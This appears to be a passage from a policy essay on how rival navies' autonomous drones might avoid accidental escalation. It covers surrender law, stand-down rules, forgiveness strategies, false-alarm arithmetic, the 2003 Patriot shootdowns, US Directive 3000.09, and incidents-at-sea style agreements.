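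Neither navy could rely on the ban on perfidy to prevent false surrenders under such an arrangement. The ban covers false claims to a protection that the law provides, and the law provides none for an uncrewed drone. If B pretended to surrender and then destroyed A, that would probably be a lawful ruse. The north would have to rely on signals that put B at a disadvantage and on facts it could verify, such as B having dumped its munitions in the sea and stopped its engine. If B used the pretence to kill sailors who had come to collect it, the southern government would also be accountable for their deaths.

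A would also have to be sure that nobody was aboard. Sparrow notes that robotic tanks may look very much like crewed ones, and that some future vehicles may operate with or without a crew. Suppose A chases a southern patrol boat that stops, points its gun at the sky and switches on every light. The law of surrender lets A sink the boat if it is uncrewed, but sinking it could be a war crime if two sailors are below deck.

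## Stand-down rules

A stand-down rule is a condition fixed in advance under which a machine pauses, breaks off or returns to base. A navy can install stand-down rules in its own drones without the other side's help, whereas signals and surrender depend on the opponent sending a believable message. Some of these rules work even if the opponent is lying or has a broken radio.

### How the rules work

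The simplest rules limit a chase by time, distance, area or ammunition. Suppose the northern engineers make A break off eight minutes after B crosses the line. A needs nine minutes to get within range, so it would turn back with B about 1.3 km ahead. At full speed A flies 16 km in eight minutes, so a 16 km limit on the chase would have the same effect. But if A slowed to B's speed, the 16 km limit would let it follow for nearly ten minutes.

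An area limit could forbid A from firing inside the disputed strip. If B keeps flying north, this doesn't restrict A in practice, because B leaves the strip after six minutes and A can't fire until the ninth. If B then turns for home, it is safe as soon as it gets back to the strip.

An ammunition limit might allow A only one of its four rounds per encounter. If B has no such limit, the two drones can exchange at most five shots instead of eight. The engineers should count warning shots separately, or the limit would give A a reason to skip the warning.

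Other rules depend on what the opponent does. Under "hold fire unless attacked", the drone's response depends on what counts as an attack. A hit is easy to define, but counting near misses or radar locks as attacks leaves more room for mistakes. A drone can also lower the loop gain by replying with less force than it received, for example by answering a warning shot with a radar lock.

Some rules depend on a human operator. Drone A already waits 20 seconds before each shot so that the operator can veto it, and a stricter rule would let it fire only with the operator's approval. An operator can also order a drone to break off and come home, but only while the radio link works. If the link fails, A's lost-link behaviour determines whether it flies home, keeps following B with its weapon switched off, attacks only targets that an operator has already approved, or carries on as before.

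Circuit breakers, like the one that paused trading in the flash crash, react to the overall pace of activity. Scharre told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that there is no good way to call a timeout in war. A navy can halt only its own side. It could program each of its drones to hold fire for a minute after detecting five shots within ten seconds, whoever fired them. This would interrupt a fight even if each response looked reasonable on its own. *The Politics of Speed*, a United Nations University article, likewise argues that governments should monitor how fast military AI responds as well as what it does.

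### Forgiving a misread move

A rule that responds to the opponent's behaviour goes wrong when the software misreads that behaviour. Game theorists study this problem with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players each choose to hold back or escalate. Each gets 3 points if both hold back and 1 if both escalate. If only one escalates, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. The tit-for-tat strategy holds back in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move.

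Suppose A and B both play tit-for-tat and hold back until A's software misreads a gust of wind as an attack. A escalates in the next round. B copies A one round later, when A is holding back again, and then A copies B. The two take turns escalating indefinitely, and each averages 2.5 per round instead of 3. In the reaction model, tit-for-tat has a coefficient of 1, so a disturbance neither grows nor dies out.

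Per Molander showed in 1985 that the long-run result is even worse if errors keep happening, however rarely. The players then spend equal time in each of the four possible combinations of moves and average 2.25, the same as if they chose every move by coin toss.

The remedy is to let some escalations pass. In 1992, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund published an analysis of generous tit-for-tat, which forgives an escalation with a fixed probability. More forgiveness ends accidental feuds sooner, but too much makes it profitable to exploit. With these payoffs the best rate is one third, which follows from two conditions:

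- An opponent who escalates once gets 5, then 3 if forgiven or 0 if not. At a forgiveness rate of f, that makes 5 + 3f on average over two rounds. Holding back twice would have brought 6, so a single escalation doesn't pay as long as f is at most 1/3.
- An opponent who always escalates gets 5 when forgiven and 1 when not, or 1 + 4f on average. Holding back brings 3 per round, so constant escalation doesn't pay as long as f is at most 1/2.

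A forgiveness rate of one third meets both conditions. If both drones forgive at this rate, a misread move leads to two retaliations on average, and the chance of ten or more is below 2%.

The figure depends on the payoffs. If the player who holds back against an escalation gets −3 instead of 0, the best rate of forgiveness rises to one half, because a harsher punishment can deter even if it comes less often. The model also assumes there is always another round. A drone that forgives an accurate shot may not survive to the next round, so engineers should reserve forgiveness for milder moves such as radar locks and close passes. A navy can forgive more than a drone can if it expects to survive the drone's loss.

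In a 1995 study, Jianzhong Wu and Robert Axelrod used computer tournaments to compare remedies for noise, where players sometimes make the wrong move by accident. Generous tit-for-tat did very well against opponents that had not adapted to noise, but a "contrite" version of tit-for-tat did better against those that had. A contrite player that escalates by mistake accepts the retaliation without hitting back, which ends the feud at once and gives opponents nothing to exploit.

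Contrition would suit a drone that fires because of a fault and detects the fault. It would not help when drone A misreads drone B, because B has done nothing wrong and A's log records a justified response. Only forgiveness works in that case, and misreadings are probably the more common problem for drones that interpret each other through cameras and radar.

### How many alarms are real

Misreadings matter most when real attacks are rare. Suppose 1 in 100 drones that approach A is hostile, and A's detector raises the alarm for 95% of hostile drones and 5% of harmless ones. Out of 10,000 approaches, 100 are hostile, and 95 of those set off the alarm. The alarm also goes off for 495 of the 9,900 harmless drones, so only 95 of the 590 alarms, or 16%, are real.

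A can look again before it responds. If the looks are independent and all of them have to agree, the results improve quickly:

| Looks that must agree | Hostile drones flagged (of 100) | Harmless drones flagged (of 9,900) | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 2 | 90 | 25 | 78% |
| 3 | 86 | 1 | 99% |

In the earlier example, the crewed patrol boat should fire once the chance of an attack exceeds 25%, while the expendable A should wait for 95%. So the boat needs two looks and A needs three.

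With each extra look, A misses a few more attackers and uses up time. If a look takes ten seconds and the drones approach each other at a combined 220 km/h, they get about 600 metres closer during each look. If they start 4 km apart, A has 49 seconds before B comes within range, enough for four looks. If B doesn't behave suspiciously until it is 1.5 km away, A has only eight seconds, which is too short for one look.

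The looks also have to be independent, which rules out a second picture from the same camera against the same low sun. If half the false alarms repeat on the second look, only about 27% of the confirmed alarms are real. A radar or a second drone to one side would help far more than another picture from the same camera.

Aambø (2026), in *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, studies the same trade-off for a coalition of four states that votes on whether to retaliate. Each state is more likely to vote for retaliation after a real attack than after a false alarm or an attack by somebody else. Aambø scores each voting rule by its rate of correct retaliation minus its rate of false retaliation. Over a range of invented probabilities, the best rule overall was to give each state one vote and retaliate if at least two voted for it. Leaving the decision to a single state was the worst.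 Excluding the case in which the states were almost guessing, the coalition retaliated under the two-vote rule after 92% of real attacks and after 12% of false alarms and attacks by somebody else.

The model is about governments, but it applies equally well to a drone with four sensors. Copying the two-vote threshold would be a mistake, however, because Aambø's score gives both kinds of error the same weight and doesn't account for how rare attacks are. If only 1 approach in 100 is hostile and a drone responds to 92% of hostile approaches and 12% of harmless ones, only about 7% of its responses will be to hostile approaches.

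In Aambø's most favourable case, each voter is right about 85% of real attacks and wrong about 5% of false ones. With 1 hostile approach in 100, the result depends heavily on how many votes A requires:

| Votes required | Real attacks answered | Share of responses that are justified |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 4 | 99% | 42% |
| 3 of 4 | 89% | 95% |

A third vote would therefore make a mistaken response much less likely and would weaken deterrence only slightly. In Aambø's model, an 89% chance of retaliation still deters any attacker whose gain from an unanswered attack is less than about eight times its loss from retaliation. Aambø assumes that the four signals are independent but acknowledges that this is highly unlikely among allies who share intelligence. Sensors on one drone are hardly more likely to be independent.

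### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. In March, one battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery's software had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The British inquiry found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed, which might well have saved it.

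On 2 April, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. According to Scharre's *Army of None*, the launchers had been on standby as a precaution after the first accident, but this precaution did not cover the software that controlled them. When the software reported an incoming ballistic missile, a commander told the crews to make the launchers ready but did not order them to fire. The control system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as launchers were available.

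The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, later compared about 41,000 coalition flights with nine Iraqi ballistic missile attacks. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for every attack, even a very low error rate was likely to kill somebody. Automatic operation would have made much more sense against the heavy missile attacks the Patriot was designed for. Scharre told Rodriguez that forces have had automatic air defences since at least the 1980s but have not widely used them in automatic mode in conflicts. This limited use makes their short list of accidents less reassuring.

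### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The best-known official stand-down rule is in Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomous weapons. The original version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), required a weapon to complete an engagement within the time its commander and operator intended. If it couldn't, it had to end the engagement or request an operator's input before continuing. The revised version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), adds a limit on geographic area and allows for other constraints.

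Neither version gives any numbers, so a commander could set a limit of two minutes or two days. Both also regulate engagements, so on a narrow reading, an American version of A could chase B for an hour without breaking the rule, as long as it didn't fire.

Semi-autonomous weapons may attack only targets that an operator has selected. The 2012 directive said that if such a weapon was aboard an uncrewed aircraft and lost contact, it was not to select new targets. The 2023 directive omits this rule. The omission may matter less than it seems, because a weapon that selects its own targets after losing contact meets the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon, and most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use. But engineers no longer have an explicit rule for lost links, only a general duty to reduce the likelihood and consequences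 of failures, which the directive says include jamming and degraded communications.

The 2023 text also added an exemption from the senior review for supervised weapons that attack only equipment and are defending uncrewed vehicles or vessels. A could fall under this exemption if it shot at B to protect another northern drone, but the rule about ending engagements would still apply.

The directive's 2023 text is probably still in force. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending on 24 July. The deadline passed in early September, apparently without a public reissue.

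The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) states that US policy does not prohibit weapons that attack without further human action. The "human judgment" that the directive requires can consist of decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A Pentagon official said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that a human operator has always been in the loop under the directive. This is wrong if it means that a person approves every attack. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review but must now notify Congress.

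Written requirements don't guarantee that anybody checks a weapon once it is in service. In October 2026, the US Government Accountability Office reported on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three of the ten officials it surveyed didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The survey was about a separate 2021 memo on responsible AI, and some of the projects were at an early stage. Without monitoring, a navy might never learn that A's time limit had stopped working.

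Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that British defence officials are considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets. One of them argued that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop." Other NATO countries are having similar debates.

That argument is strongest where the enemy is fast and jams the link, as in Ukraine, where drones increasingly choose targets themselves when jamming cuts off the pilot. It is much weaker over the disputed strip, where A's engineers can accept the loss of a drone. A country that gives up human approval could keep the other stand-down rules, since a weapon that chooses its own targets can still have a time limit, a boundary and a single round. In AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), Admiral Frank Bradley,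 the head of US Special Operations Command, asks for confidence that AI will deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered", and such limits would go some way towards providing it.

### When the opponent does not stop

An opponent who knows a rule can plan around it. If the southern navy learns that A always turns back after eight minutes, it can send B over the line whenever B has a 4 km lead. The north can keep the number secret, or have A choose it at random. If A draws a time limit between six and 12 minutes for each chase, with every value equally likely, the southern navy can't know whether A will continue for the nine minutes A needs. Half the time it will. The north still knows that no chase will last longer than 12 minutes.

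Keeping stand-down rules secret lowers an opposing drone's yield value, because the drone doesn't know when its pursuer will stop. A navy could publish the rules that protect an opponent who leaves, such as a ban on firing at drones flying home, and keep secret the ones that an intruder could use to stay longer. Forgiveness needs less secrecy, as long as its rate is low enough that an opponent gains nothing by exploiting it.

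"Hold fire unless attacked" is harder to protect from exploitation. If B has come only to take photographs, it can finish the job without attacking while A watches. The north could respond by sending a crewed boat or blocking B's view, or it could accept the loss of some secrets to avoid an incident. That loss may be too great if the photographs would help the south plan an invasion.

The danger of stopping first depends mostly on what could be lost. Suppose A and B are exchanging fire, and A pauses but will resume if B fires again. This gives B one unopposed shot, with a 40% chance of a hit. Losing A is a harm of 1, so pausing adds at most 0.4 to the north's expected harm. If a successful pause would avoid an incident with a harm of 20, A should pause even if the chance of success is only 3%. Losing the crewed patrol boat would be a harm of 60, so the same shot would add 24, and the boat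 should not pause even if the exchange would otherwise be certain to end in an incident.

A's speed also helps. A is 20 km/h faster, so B can't catch up if A turns away before it stops firing. B would take a much greater risk by stopping first, since A could close in. The navy with faster drones is therefore better placed to begin disengaging. In a battle between swarms at a few hundred metres, neither side has time to withdraw, and a side that held its fire for 20 seconds could lose most of its drones. A conditional pause would limit the damage, but every drone would have to detect the first enemy shot, and a single misread flash would restart the fight. Limits that keep swarms apart are likely to work better than pauses after the shooting has begun.

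Jamming blocks a recall order, often when the operators most need it. As UNU points out, nobody can correct errors in a weapon's built-in software once it is on its mission. But A's clock and its count of remaining rounds need no radio, so its time and ammunition limits still work under jamming. An area limit is less secure because A has to know its location, and the south can jam or falsify satellite navigation signals. If A's backup navigation can be wrong by up to 1 km, the engineers should make A stop firing 1 km before it reaches the strip.

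The engineers can also make A's permission to fire expire after 60 seconds unless the operator renews it with a signed message. Jamming would then disarm A within a minute instead of leaving it armed and outside the operator's control. The south could exploit this by jamming A whenever B crossed the line, but A could still follow B and record what it did.

That loss is acceptable on a peacetime patrol. In Ukraine, where jamming is common, a drone that needed a new permission every minute would often be useless as a weapon. If war broke out, a navy could let its commanders extend the permission before launch to an hour or a whole flight. But they would feel the most pressure to extend it in a crisis, before any shots were fired, when the one-minute limit would be most useful.

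## Agreements between states on encounters between machines

A navy that adopts stand-down rules on its own can't be sure that the other side's drones have similar limits, or that their software will recognise a pause. An agreement can help with both problems and give the two governments a way to talk when a machine goes wrong. Diplomats call such arrangements confidence-building measures, which are steps that rivals take to avoid a war neither wants, usually without giving up any weapons.

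### What an agreement adds

In the reaction model, B answered A's radar lock with a warning shot because the two sides scored the lock differently. If both navies agree to score a lock as 2, B's coefficient of 0.8 produces a response of 1.6, which is milder than a lock, and neither navy has to change its coefficient.

An agreement can also change what each navy expects. Suppose the northern navy has to choose between programming A to hold fire and programming it to shoot first. If both drones hold fire, each navy gets 6. If A shoots at a drone that holds fire, the north gets 5, because it wins the fight but has an incident to explain. If both shoot, each gets 2, and a navy whose drone holds fire while the other shoots gets 0. If q is the chance that B will hold fire, holding fire is better for the north when

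6q > 5q + 2(1 − q), or q > 2/3

If the northern navy puts the chance that the southern drone will hold fire at 50%, it should program its own drone to shoot. If a signed agreement raises that estimate to 80%, it should program its drone to hold fire, even though its preferences haven't changed. But if shooting first is worth 8 to the north, shooting is better whatever the chance, and a southern promise to hold fire makes no difference.

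Such agreements work mainly between states that would both rather avoid a fight. India and China had several agreements to reduce tension along their border, but their troops fought deadly clashes from 2020 onwards. Thomas Shugart's *Autonomy and International Stability* (Center for a New American Security, 2024) says the agreements may still have saved lives, because they led the soldiers to fight with fists and clubs instead of guns.

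A channel for explaining accidents is useful because explanations don't happen by themselves, as in Payne's wargame, where the models gave none. A standing procedure would make such a message routine, though not necessarily believable. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, points out that lying is easier when a technology leaves little evidence of planned wrongdoing, and easier still without agreed rules. The northern government would be more convincing if it also handed over A's log and grounded every drone with the same software for a month.

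### The Incidents at Sea Agreement and its successors

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships often harassed each other and sometimes collided. The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972. It requires ships to keep clear of each other, even when one is shadowing the other. Crews may not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at passing ships, and pilots may not simulate attacks on ships or aircraft or perform aerobatics over ships. Each side gives notice of dangerous exercises, usually three to five days ahead, and the two exchange information about incidents through their naval attachés. Their officers also meet every year to review the agreement. The agreement does not limit the number of ships or weapons.

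Collisions and near-collisions became fewer and less severe, according to CNAS, but they did not stop. In 1988, Soviet warships bumped two American ships in the Black Sea. Horowitz thinks the agreement reduced the risk of accidental conflict only mildly. How much the agreement contributed to the improvement is hard to say, since relations between the superpowers were already improving in 1972. But the yearly meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, when relations were much worse, which suggests that both navies found them useful.

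The agreement covers only manned aircraft. Shugart (2024) points out in *Uncrewed but Confident* that the Russian manoeuvres that brought down the American drone over the Black Sea in 2023 would have broken the agreement if the drone had carried a crew. He doubts that better rules would have prevented the collision, because a state that wants to break a rule can do so. The agreement also applies only on and over the high seas. If the northern and southern states both regard the disputed strip as territorial waters, an agreement that copied the 1972 text might not apply in the one place where A and B are likely to meet.

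In 2014, 21 navies adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea at the Western Pacific Naval Symposium. It provides standard signals and radio phrases and lists actions that commanders should avoid, such as pointing a fire-control radar at another ship. The code is voluntary and doesn't cover coast guards. It mentions uncrewed aircraft, but its definition of a warship leaves out uncrewed vessels. Shugart notes that it provides no means of communicating with uncrewed systems or between them.

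A 2014 memorandum between the United States and China has similar gaps. Under it, commanders are not to point lasers at the other side's personnel, but it doesn't cover blinding a drone's camera or jamming its control link. The general rules of the sea don't fit uncrewed craft well either. According to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*, some call for precautions that a vessel without a crew can't take, such as keeping a lookout on duty at all times.

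### The autonomous incidents agreement

Horowitz and Scharre proposed an equivalent for machines in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). They describe possible provisions, not a finished treaty. The agreement wouldn't have to be legally binding, but the two sides would probably need to write it down so that each knew what to expect.

Such an agreement would mainly set rules for how machines behave when they meet. One model is maritime prize law, which developed from the 12th century and governed which ships a captain could attack in wartime and how he had to treat their crews. A captain far from home had to act on his own, much as a drone does without a radio link. The navies might agree to keep A and B at least 3 km apart, which would leave the northern operator time to veto a shot even if the drones turned towards each other. A could follow B home, but no closer than 3 km.

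Horowitz and Scharre write that each rule would ideally be self-enforcing, meaning that a side would harm itself by breaking it. An army that refuses to take prisoners, for example, gives its enemies a reason to fight to the death. A ban on firing at drones that are flying home would also be self-enforcing, since the southern navy could respond to each breach by making its drones fight at worse odds. B would gain from breaking a ban on taking photographs, so that rule would not enforce itself. Prize law failed in the First World War for a similar reason. Submarines had to surface to comply, which made them easy to sink, so governments turned to unrestricted submarine warfare. A rule requiring A to fly within 500 metres of B to identify it before firing would probably fail too.

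The two sides could also tell each other whenever they deploy autonomous systems in a disputed area, and let their officers ask questions. If the north announced that drones of A's type would patrol the strip and turn back at the northern line, the southern engineers would have to guess much less. The north would be unwise to announce the patrol hours, because the south would then know when to send B.

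A hotline between the navies could help during a nine-minute chase if officers on both sides answered quickly. It couldn't interrupt a five-second exchange of fire, but it might prevent another one.

If the two states can't agree on rules, either can declare its own. A government might announce that its drones will fire back if fired at, but never fire first. If every state did this and meant it, no drone would deliberately start a fight, but a mistake could still start one. Suppose each drone mistakes something harmless for a shot in one encounter out of 1,000. With two drones in each encounter and 100 encounters a year, the annual chance of at least one such mistake is about 18%. Both drones would then be following their declared rules when they returned fire.

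States could use paint, lights or a radio broadcast to mark how autonomous a machine is, but this is probably the weakest provision. A lamp that means "an operator can veto this drone's shots" is only a claim, unlike the real missiles a fighter pilot shows by tipping a wing. If one state's drones kept further away from drones without a veto, the other state might switch the lamp off permanently, even on drones whose operators do have a veto. Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge that states would need strong incentives to mark machines truthfully, and that operators have sometimes misunderstood even their own systems.

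The simplest provision to apply would keep autonomous weapons out of certain areas. If A stayed north of the strip and B stayed south of it, they would be at least 10 km apart and would need almost two and a half minutes to come within range, even flying straight at each other. Each drone's 15 km radar could cover the strip's full width from its own side. The obstacle is political, because withdrawing a patrol can look like giving up a claim. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 dealt with this by stating that nothing done under it would strengthen or weaken any state's territorial claims. A similar clause might help here, but only if both governments admitted that there was a dispute.

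Shugart proposes adding a signal that a drone has "gone rogue", meaning that it is no longer under effective control. If A crossed the southern line with a broken receiver, a prompt signal could show that the crossing was a recovery problem and not an attack. He also recommends extending the US-China rules to uncrewed craft. Under one of those rules, neither side should board or salvage the other's military vessels or aircraft without consent. Extending that rule to drones would raise B's yield value if B had to ditch, because the southern navy would no longer expect the north to read B's software.

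Horowitz returned to the idea in 2026 with modest expectations. He thinks such an agreement would work best in peacetime, and would be useful partly because it is hard to convince a rival that something software did was an accident. But he warns that governments may fear revealing their capabilities, or helping a rival make its systems more reliable and therefore more effective. That fear makes sense for a strike drone, but over the strip, the north might benefit from more reliable southern drones, since fewer of them would stray.

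The proposal is still undeveloped, partly because so few people have worked on it. The charity Founders Pledge gave CNAS $100,000 to study whether such an agreement was feasible. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* reports that after a one-day workshop, a participant guessed that the group had spent more hours on the subject that day than everyone before them combined.

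### What the other side could check

Altmann and Sauer's doubts about inspecting weapons' software apply to any agreement that limits it. Horowitz and Scharre reply that other states can observe what a drone does even if they can't read its code. This is a good answer for some rules, but not for others. CNAS lists what states could and could not readily verify about uncrewed systems, and its distinctions give the following results for A:

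| Rule for A | Could the southern navy check it? |
|---|---|
| Stay at least 3 km from other drones | Yes, by radar |
| Stay out of the strip | Yes, by radar |
| Broadcast its position | Yes, by comparing the broadcast with radar |
| Carry no weapon | Sometimes, by looking |
| Wait for an operator's veto before firing | No |
| Fire only if fired on | Not reliably |

The rules that people most want to impose on autonomous weapons are at the bottom of the table. The southern navy can sometimes see a weapon but can't tell whether a person is controlling it, so keeping all armed drones out of the strip would be better than banning only the autonomous ones.

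Even when the south can observe whether A follows a rule, it needs many encounters to learn much. If A broke the 3 km rule 3% of the time, the chance of no violations in 100 encounters would be about 5%. A clean record over 100 encounters is therefore fairly good evidence that A breaks the rule less often than that. But the record applies only to the same software in similar conditions. A northern update could make it useless, and the south learns little from 100 calm encounters about how A behaves when someone jams it or shoots at it. The southern navy could find out by provoking A, but this might start the fight that the agreement was supposed to prevent.

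Rules can also make a crisis worse. CNAS warns that a government may use a violation to justify escalating. If a gust carried A to within 2.9 km of B, the southern government could complain of a breach, whereas without the rule it could complain only of a close pass. Allowing for small errors would help, as it would with B's signed promise to leave.

China's attitude to verification also complicates any agreement with the United States. Chinese experts tend to believe that inspections favour the stronger side, and their government tends to want trust before verification, whereas Western governments usually hope that verification will build trust.

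### Where diplomacy stands

No two states appear to have signed an autonomous incidents agreement. The United States launched a Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy in The Hague in February 2023, and sixty countries have endorsed it, according to Horowitz. It is voluntary and grew out of the Pentagon's principles. Its measures include testing systems and being able to deactivate any that behave in unintended ways. It covers how a state manages its own forces, so if the northern and southern states both endorsed it, A and B might be better tested but still wouldn't share a definition of a radar lock.

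States have negotiated over a treaty mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Governments gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and to recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews, a Turkish news channel. Most countries wanted binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them, according to Yeni Şafak, a Turkish newspaper. The conference chose the word "develop" after some delegations objected to "negotiate". The convention works by consensus, so a few objectors can hold up a decision.

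The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the result and noted that 163 states had supported negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before. It wants a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, with restrictions on the others. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026), its main concern is that users can't reliably predict or limit the effects of such weapons, which makes it hard to comply with the rules that protect civilians. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, makes similar demands and called the mandate "watered-down". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, was more positive and said a binding instrument was still possible.

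A binding treaty would be harder to abandon than a declaration, and could include states that would not join a voluntary code. But the Geneva debate is about human control of weapons and which people they may kill. Drones A and B attack only uncrewed aircraft, so a ban on targeting people would leave both legal. A ban on unpredictable weapons might affect them, depending on whether "unpredictable" includes a drone that behaves as its engineers expect until it meets a rival. To protect civilians, the ICRC has also recommended limits on how long and over what area an autonomous weapon may operate. These limits would also work as stand-down rules for both drones.

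The case for voluntary measures is that governments can adopt them sooner, and alone if necessary. CNAS and the Hoover Institution, another American think tank, ran a wargame about a future crisis in the South China Sea in which both the United States and China had large fleets of drones. The players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for their drones even if China rejected the rules, or agreed to them and then broke them. Shugart told Breaking Defense that the United States would give up little, because it would probably program its drones to follow such rules anyway. Adopting the rules would mean fewer American drones behaving in confusing ways, regardless of how Chinese drones behaved.

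This is persuasive for rules that require little sacrifice, such as keeping a safe distance, but less so for rules that give the other side an advantage. Shugart himself expects that both sides might set the measures aside in a full-blown crisis, though they might also set aside a treaty.

The newest arrangement is between the United States and China. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to the Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper. It is unclear whether the two governments would use the channel for a clash between drones. If they did, an official in Washington could explain a shot in the South China Sea only after learning from the navy what the drone had done.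 That might take hours, during which the other drones in the area would still be following the rules their engineers had given them.
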